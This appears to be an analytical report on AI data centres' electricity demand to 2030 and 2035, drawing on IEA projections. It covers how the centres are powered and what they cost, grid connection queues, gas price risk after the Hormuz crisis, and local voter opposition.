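The Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. Large cloud companies and newer AI-focused rivals announced about $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, almost all the cash their businesses generate. They would need to keep spending at about that rate for five years, and they are increasingly borrowing to fund it. If investors lose confidence, construction could slow quickly.

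A fall in investment would slow growth in electricity use more than it would cut existing use, because companies usually keep using expensive servers they have already paid for. Even in the Headwinds Case, electricity use rises by 72% between 2025 and 2030.

The projections for 2035 are less reliable than those for 2030. Growth was 17% in 2025, and in the Base Case it slows from about 14% a year before 2030 to 5% a year afterwards. The IEA's projections of server shipments extend only about five years ahead, and Spencer and Singh call the later figures exploratory. They see a greater chance that demand will exceed the projection after 2030, when chip and power shortages should have eased. The gap between the highest and lowest cases grows from 175 TWh in 2030 to almost 700 TWh in 2035.

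### Why developers' plans give much larger numbers

Developers' plans imply far more demand than the IEA projects. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The IEA's Base Case projects only 27 GW of data centre capacity in all of Europe in 2030. If the British projects were all built and ran at the usual 48% of capacity, they would use 210 TWh a year, compared with the 114 TWh the IEA projects for Europe.

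Texas has an even larger queue. Requests to connect large users of electricity rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, and about three-quarters of the 2024 total came from data centres. By comparison, the state's record peak demand is 85 GW, and the entire United States has 100 GW of data centre capacity in 2030 in the Base Case.

Most of the gap comes from counting every application as a data centre that will be built. A developer may apply for connections in three places and build in the one that offers power first, so one project appears three times. Some requests are speculative, and others come from companies that have no chips, customers or finance yet. Operators also tend to request a larger connection than they need at first and install servers gradually. The queues are useful evidence of how much developers would like to build, but the IEA's method is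 better suited to estimating consumption in 2030 because every data centre needs servers.

Estimates of chip supply are much closer to the IEA's figures. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh think memory production could support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, while companies add about 20 GW a year by 2030 in the Base Case. A gigawatt of servers uses roughly 5 TWh a year, including cooling. If companies added 5 GW more than in the Base Case in each of the five years, consumption in 2030 would be about 125 TWh higher, exceeding even the Lift-Off Case. Part of the difference may arise because the IEA uses the power that servers actually draw, which is often below their rated maximum.

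The 2026 Outlook also warned that fewer than 100 planned projects could together need as much power as Britain does at its peak, according to JRJ's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese report on the Outlook.

### The share of world demand growth

The IEA forecasts that world electricity demand will rise by 5,400 TWh, from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth. Data centres account for 460 TWh of the increase, or just under 9%, and AI-focused data centres alone account for about 315 TWh, or 6%. If total demand grew by only 3% a year, as it did in 2025, the same 460 TWh would be about 10% of the increase.

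Over the longer period from 2024 to 2035, data centres account for a smaller share of the growth in electricity demand. They add about 780 TWh in the Base Case, or 7% of the roughly 11,000 TWh that the world adds under current policies. Electric vehicles add about 60% more than data centres, air conditioning almost twice as much, and household appliances more than twice as much. Industry, electric heating and all remaining uses together add about seven times as much. In the Lift-Off Case, data centres would add about 1,220 TWh, roughly as much as electric vehicles.

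Data centres would then use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2035, with a range of 2.4% to 4.2% across the four cases. A year earlier, PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* put the top of the range at around 4.4%. Birol was right to call AI a driver of demand, but electricity use would grow almost as fast without it.

AI may affect energy demand more through the economy than through data centres. Spencer and Singh estimate that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 6 to 19 EJ in 2035, while data centres use about 4 EJ in the Base Case. Wider use of AI to run factories, buildings and transport more efficiently could save about 13 EJ. The growth and savings estimates are much less certain than the data centre estimate, and the IEA leaves them out of its Outlook scenarios.

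### Where data centres dominate

The United States and China account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in data centre electricity use to 2030:

| Region | 2025 | 2030 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 224 TWh | 426 TWh | 44% |
| China | 117 TWh | 277 TWh | 35% |
| Europe | 72 TWh | 114 TWh | 9% |
| All others | 72 TWh | 128 TWh | 12% |

Birol's description fits the United States well. Data centres accounted for around 50% of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American demand will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. If the country uses about 15% of the world's electricity, data centres will make up around 45% of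 that growth, and their share of American consumption will rise from about 5% to 9%. Without them, demand would grow by about 1.1% a year, so they explain most of the acceleration.

China's data centres are also growing quickly, but if the country's electricity demand grows by 5% a year, they will account for only about 6% of the increase to 2030. For the world outside the United States, the figure is about 5%.

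A few large projects could push electricity use in smaller markets above the projections. The IEA expects data centres in the Middle East to use 3 TWh in 2030, yet developers there have proposed almost 10 GW. A single 1 GW site running at 48% of its capacity would use 4.2 TWh, more than the projection for the whole region.

National averages also understate data centres' share of electricity use in some areas, because operators build close together. They want fast network connections, skilled workers and customers nearby, so about 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in clusters of at least 500 MW. Data centres use as much as 20–30% of the electricity in the states, cities or regions that host these clusters. In Ireland, where most data centres are around Dublin, they used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2023, according to its Central Statistics Office.

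AI data centres are larger than other data centres but not much more remote. Spencer and Singh examined 21 large American AI sites of 600 MW to 5 GW and found that 19 were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Once complete, even the smallest should use as much electricity as 600,000 households, several times the number in a city of 100,000 people. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 GW of grid connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

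## What will power the AI build-out

The world is adding enough generating capacity to supply AI, but AI companies need electricity at particular sites within a few years. To match the yearly electricity use of a 1 GW data centre campus, a company would need about 4 GW of solar panels, less than 1% of what the world installs in a year. Those panels are little help if the nearest power line has no spare capacity, and they produce nothing at night. Many developers are therefore turning to gas, mainly in the United States, while also signing contracts for renewables and nuclear power.

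### Where data centres get their electricity

Most data centres use their local grid's mix of power. The 2024 figures below come from the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*. The 2030 shares are calculated from Spencer and Singh's newer projections.

| Data centres in | Renewables | Gas | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 27% | 26% | 30% | 15% |
| World, 2030 | About 35% | About 32% | About 20% | About 12% |
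| United States, 2024 | 24% | Over 40% | About 15% | About 20% |
| China, 2024 | Nearly 20% | A few per cent | Nearly 70% | Nearly 10% |

Gas is the largest source of new supply in the United States, adding more than 130 TWh a year between 2024 and 2030, compared with 110 TWh from renewables, according to the IEA. In China, coal and renewables each add nearly 90 TWh. The IEA expects the balance to shift after 2030, with renewables and nuclear supplying more than half of the electricity for data centres in the United States and nearly 60% in China by 2035.

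Projections of how data centres will be powered to 2030 have shifted towards gas. In the IEA's 2025 projections, renewables met nearly half of the growth in data centre demand. In the 2026 figures from Spencer and Singh, renewables meet about 40% of it, adding a little over 200 TWh out of roughly 500, while gas-fired generation for data centres more than doubles to 340 TWh. Generating that much would take around 65 billion cubic metres of gas a year, less than 2% of current world gas use.

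These shares describe the electricity that data centres physically use, which is often dirtier than the electricity they buy under contract. Under a power purchase agreement (PPA), a company buys a plant's output at a fixed price for years. The plant may be hundreds of kilometres away, and a data centre with a solar contract still runs on gas or coal at night. Data centre companies have signed renewable PPAs equal to almost half of the sector's electricity use. Renewables make up a much smaller share of the electricity it physically uses.

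### What a 1 GW campus would need

A campus that can draw 1 GW and runs at 80% load on average uses:

1 GW × 8.76 × 0.8 = about 7 TWh a year

Gas plants with 50% efficiency would burn 14 TWh of gas a year to supply 7 TWh of electricity. A $10 per MWh rise in the gas price would add $140 million a year to the fuel bill.

Solar panels with a capacity factor of 20% would avoid that risk, but the campus would need 4 GW of them. They could produce several times what the campus uses at noon in summer, but they would produce nothing at night. The campus would need batteries holding about 11 GWh to run for 14 hours without sun, and it would still need the grid or backup plants during a week of cloud. A mix of wind and solar needs less storage because wind also blows at night.

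The chips cost far more than the power. Spencer and Singh put the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computing equipment, at $40,000–50,000 per kW, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant. A 1 GW data centre would therefore cost $40–50 billion, or $8–10 billion a year if spread over five years, a plausible working life for AI chips.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
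| Gas becomes $10 per MWh more expensive | $140 million |
| All electricity, at $60 per MWh | $420 million |
| Extra cost of paying $200 per MWh instead of $60 | $980 million |
| The campus itself, over five years | $8–10 billion |

A company loses $22–27 million for each day its chips sit idle, so the $10 rise in gas prices costs it as much in a year as five or six days of delay. Even paying $200 per MWh adds only about a tenth to its yearly costs. The last row is somewhat too high because the buildings last longer than five years, but halving it would not change the conclusion that operators can afford expensive electricity if it comes much sooner. They can't recover the cost if customers do not pay enough for the AI, and a private power plant then adds to the loss.

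### Queues for connections and equipment

Developers can build a data centre faster than almost anything that supplies it with power. Spencer and Singh give these typical times:

| What the project needs | Time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| A grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |

Before connecting a large user, the grid operator has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load and what it must upgrade. Speculative applications slow this work for everyone. Several operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, and some connect projects in the order they are ready instead of the order they applied.

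AI companies are only partly responsible for the shortage of turbines. World orders rose by 70% in 2025 and exceeded two years of factory output, but buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of them, mostly for reasons other than AI. American buyers ordered about 54 GW, of which about 10% was meant to power data centres directly. Another 24 GW went to states where data centres use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. Even counting both amounts in full, data centres account for little more than a fifth of world orders. Some buyers also ordered early because they feared longer waits, which added to the delays.

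A company that avoids the grid still needs a pipeline with room for more gas and permits for its plant. Where limits on noise and air pollution are strict, some developers use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

### Building a gas plant at the data centre

The largest data centre to have used onsite generation as its main supply is in Tennessee, and its description matches xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. According to Spencer and Singh, it ran on more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then cut back when it got a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries. Developers call this a "bridge to power". The turbines supply the site until it gets a grid connection and can serve as backup afterwards.

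Others plan to do the same on a much larger scale, but few have started building. Worldwide, about 5.6 GW of onsite gas plants for data centres are under construction, more than 70 GW are in development and developers have proposed another 21 GW. Most of this is in the United States. Kauf put the American total at only 47 GW in June 2026, so the total depends heavily on which plans one counts.

Satellite images give a better idea of progress. The IEA tracked 63 sites with a planned 50 GW:

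| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No work on site | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Preparing the site | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

Work began on many sites within a year, but hardly any new capacity was finished. The IEA projects 15–27 GW by 2030, far below the announced total. In the United States, such plants would cover 6–13% of the growth in data centre capacity.

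Onsite power is expensive because a campus needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Suppose a campus needs 1 GW and installs 20 turbines of 50 MW each, and each is available 95% of the time. All 20 would be available together only 36% of the time (0.95^20). With 26 turbines, or 30% more capacity than it needs, the campus would fall short for about two hours a year if failures are independent. Spencer and Singh put the usual excess at 30–70%. If all the turbines depend on one pipeline, a break would stop them all, so a careful operator also stores liquid fuel or keeps diesel generators.

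The spare turbines raise the cost of each unit of electricity. With cheap American gas and turbines that are available 85% of the time, onsite power costs $180–220 per MWh, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60 for grid power. More reliable turbines narrow the gap but do not close it in much of the United States. In Europe, onsite power cost $190–300 at 2025 gas prices, while industry paid an average of $150 for grid power.

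Gas turbines also respond too slowly to match sudden changes in the power demand of AI chips. Thousands of chips can start or stop a calculation together, and in one recorded case the load of an AI training block jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine takes about five minutes to reach full power. Batteries can respond almost at once, which is why the IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of longer-lasting battery storage by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. This excludes the short-term backup batteries that most data centres already have.

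### Contracts for renewables and nuclear power

Technology companies signed about 40% of corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, covering more than 40 TWh a year for data centres. These contracts can get a new wind or solar farm built, because banks lend more readily to a project with a guaranteed buyer. A contract adds no generation if the farm would have been built anyway, and the totals do not separate the two cases.

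Google and Microsoft aim to go further by 2030 and match their electricity use with low-emissions supply in every hour. This forces them to pay for batteries or for plants that run at night. Spencer and Singh report that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can cover up to 80% of hours at a similar cost to yearly matching, but that covering almost every hour costs more.

Nuclear and geothermal plants can run day and night, and several companies have signed deals for them:

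| Buyer and supplier | Power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Constellation | 835 MW from Three Mile Island Unit 1 | Closed reactor, due to restart in 2027 |
| Amazon and Talen | Up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant | Already running, contract signed in 2025 |
| Meta with Vistra, Oklo, TerraPower and others | More than 6 GW of nuclear power | Partly existing reactors, partly designs not yet built |
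| Google and Ormat | Up to 150 MW of geothermal power | Contract signed in 2026 for new plants |
| Meta and Sage Geosystems | Up to 150 MW of geothermal power | Contract signed for a new type of plant |

Microsoft's deal adds to supply because it reopens a closed reactor, but Amazon's contract is for a plant that already serves the grid. If the data centre takes that plant's output, other customers will need power from elsewhere, which in the short run is likely to mean burning more gas or coal.

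Much of the interest is in small modular reactors (SMRs), which manufacturers hope to make largely in factories. Planned SMR capacity for data centres rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in early 2026, though many of the agreements are conditional. SMRs may become important in the 2030s, but the first commercial plants should start only around 2030, too late to power the data centres that companies are building now. The IEA projects that nuclear output for data centres will rise by about 45 TWh by 2030, roughly what 6 GW of reactors generate in a year.

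### Using less power when the grid is full

Data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to draw less power from the grid when demand peaks. Operators build grids for peak demand, so most lines and plants have spare capacity the rest of the year. The IEA calculated that existing power systems could take all the data centre capacity it projects to 2035 if data centres were flexible for 0.1–1% of hours, or 9 to 88 hours a year.

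A campus can run on its own batteries or generators in those hours, reduce its cooling for a while, or move or postpone computing. Training a model is easier to postpone than answering a customer. But companies that rent out data-centre space often do not know which of their tenants' tasks are urgent, and their contracts may penalise interruptions.

Ordinary electricity prices give data center operators little reason to pause computing. An idle hour costs the 1 GW campus about $1 million in unused equipment and saves it 800 MWh, so pausing pays only when electricity costs more than about $1,100–1,400 per MWh. A faster grid connection is a much better incentive. If the campus shut down completely for 88 hours a year, it would lose about 18 days of computing over five years, so it would gain computing time overall if the agreement got it connected a month earlier. With batteries or generators,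 it would lose much less.

### Does AI demand help clean power or fossil fuels?

AI companies have money, want power quickly and will sign long contracts, which makes them unusually good customers for new technology. Spencer and Singh report that one data centre operator agreed to buy from a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous record holder. If such orders bring down the cost of long-lasting batteries or SMRs, other electricity users will benefit. Solar panels with batteries are also among the fastest plants to build. In Texas, batteries are the largest technology in the queue of new power projects, and wind and solar together total 225 GW, compared with 57 GW for gas.

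Gas projects in Texas have doubled since April 2025, and onsite plants for data centres make up more than a third of the gas capacity planned in the United States. A gas plant can run for decades, much longer than the chips it was built to power, and its owner will want to keep selling electricity.

Politicians have also used AI to argue for coal. In April 2025 President Trump signed measures to expand coal mining and coal use, partly to power data centres, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025). It is hard to tell how many coal plants stay open because of AI, since the administration also favours coal for other reasons. AI's reliance on coal is more direct in China, because most data centres there are in the east, where coal dominates the grid. The Chinese government is trying to reduce that reliance by steering new data centres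 to the west, which has more wind and sun.

The fossil share of the extra power depends partly on how fast demand grows. Fossil fuels supply a little over 40% of the growth to 2030 in the Base Case of the IEA's 2025 study, but nearly 50% in Lift-Off, its highest-demand case. Coal power for data centres grows twice as fast in Lift-Off as in the Base Case. Existing coal and gas plants can run for more hours, while new wind and solar farms have to wait for grid connections. Slower growth in AI would therefore reduce fossil generation by more than fossil fuels' average share of supply suggests.

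The 2025 study projected that emissions from data centres' electricity would peak at about 320 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 and fall to 300 million by 2035. Spencer and Singh now project around 350 million in 2035. That would be about 1% of the world's present energy emissions, so the upward revision hardly affects the global total.

### Gas prices after the Hormuz crisis

The crisis made gas a much riskier fuel for data centres in Europe and Asia than in the United States. European gas rose from about €33 per MWh before the war to €87 on 2 December. That increase adds about €760 million to the 1 GW campus's yearly fuel bill of €460 million. The added cost would be higher for an onsite plant in Europe, whose turbines Spencer and Singh assume are only 40% efficient. Its electricity would cost roughly €130 per MWh more than at 2025 gas prices.

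Limited export capacity kept American gas largely separate from this market, and steady US electricity prices suggest that the country's gas did not become much more expensive. At about $14 per MWh, the price Spencer and Singh assume for cheap American gas, the campus would pay around $190 million a year for fuel.

This advantage may shrink. Companies plan to add about 150 billion cubic metres a year of American LNG export capacity by 2030, around six times the gas needed to generate the extra gas-fired power for American data centres. The more gas the country can export, the more closely domestic gas prices will follow prices abroad. Fixed-price fuel contracts would protect a data centre from price rises for a time.

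Japan is more exposed to gas shocks. It imports nearly all its gas, and data centres are on course to account for more than half of the growth in its electricity demand to 2030, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*. In 2025 the IEA projected that renewables and nuclear would supply nearly 60% of the electricity for data centres in Japan and South Korea by 2030, up from 35%, which would limit the damage from another shock.

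The war also threatened the supply of chips. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and keeping equipment clean. Spencer and Singh write that Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. In the spring, their factories were relying on stocks and other suppliers. The fighting near Hormuz could therefore have delayed processors even for an American data centre with its own gas well.

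### Who pays for the grid

New data centres can raise or lower other people's bills. Much of the cost of a power system is fixed, so a customer who steadily uses spare capacity helps to pay for existing lines, while one who needs new lines and plants adds to the cost. Between 2019 and 2024, American states with faster growth in electricity demand generally did not have larger price increases. But most of the AI boom came later, and state averages do not show the effects near a large cluster of data centres.

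The clearest warning that data centres can raise consumers' bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in a region that includes Virginia's large data centre cluster. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and consumers bear the cost. Prices hit the legal maximum in two auctions in a row, and PJM's independent monitor named forecasts of data centre demand as a key cause. Consumers can therefore pay more because of a data centre that has not opened yet, or that nobody ever builds. Delays in connecting new plants and changes to the auction rules also pushed prices up.

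How a utility charges for the grid determines who bears the risk that a large customer uses less electricity than planned. Suppose a utility builds lines for a data center campus and has to recover $100 million a year. If it charges by the amount of electricity used and the campus uses half of what it planned, the campus pays $50 million and other customers pay the rest. If the contract requires the campus to pay for at least 80% of its planned use, other customers pay only $20 million.

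Spencer and Singh report that Virginia has approved rules of this kind. From January 2027, users above 25 MW with a steady load will face minimum charges, long commitments and fees for leaving early. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what other large customers pay. Ireland increasingly requires large new users to bring their own generation. Several technology companies have also signed a voluntary pledge with the White House to limit the effect on other consumers' bills.

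Onsite power does not fully solve the problem. If a data centre leaves the grid or draws much less from it, other customers have to cover more of the grid's fixed costs. If it keeps a connection for emergencies, the utility still has to maintain enough capacity to serve it.

### Voters against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction. Only one town sided with data centres, according to CNBC and Bloomberg reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) adds concerns about land use and a wish for local control.

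These places don't represent the whole country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organised. Still, such a lopsided result is hard to dismiss. Opposition was already disrupting projects before the vote, and in the second quarter of 2025 alone it blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion. A local ban may only move a project to the next county, but the developer then has to apply for a new site and often a new grid connection.

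State governments could do more to slow construction. Democrats who had promised to rein in data centres won races for Congress and for governor, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026), though voters had many other reasons to choose them. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) notes that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, but he cannot repeal it from the US Senate, so Hinojosa and the Texas legislature matter more here. At least 37 states offered data centres tax incentives in late 2025, and repealing them would be an easy way for legislatures to start.

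### Electricity as an advantage in AI

Birol thinks that electricity will help decide which countries lead in AI. In the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, he said that countries offering "secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity" would be a step ahead. *IEA Başkanı Fatih Birol* (Kaya, 2026) reports that he argued in September 2026 that a country's future strength would depend on its ability to produce enough cheap electricity. In a speech reported in Harici's *Fatih Birol declares the start of the global age of electricity*, he said that technology and electricity would settle the competition, and that China was ahead of Europe and the United States in electricity infrastructure.

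Quaglione (2026), in *Energy will decide the AI race*, goes further, arguing that China is preparing for the next stage while the United States is complacent about its lead in chips and models. Abundant power could make up for some of China's disadvantage in chips. If Chinese chips needed twice as much electricity for the same work, the 1 GW campus would need 2 GW and spend another $420 million a year on power at $60 per MWh. A country that can build power plants and lines quickly can afford that, but it would also have to make enough chips.

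So far, a shortage of electricity has not put the United States behind China. The IEA expects the United States to add more data centre consumption than China by 2030, despite its long queues. Spencer and Singh report that Chinese officials have warned against building too many data centres and that developers in China have cancelled many projects. A successful AI industry evidently needs chips, capital and customers as well as power.

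Speed is probably worth the most to AI companies of the three qualities Birol listed. Cutting the price of electricity from $60 to $30 per MWh would save the 1 GW campus about $1 billion over five years. The campus would lose the same amount if its installed chips sat idle for roughly six weeks waiting for a grid connection.
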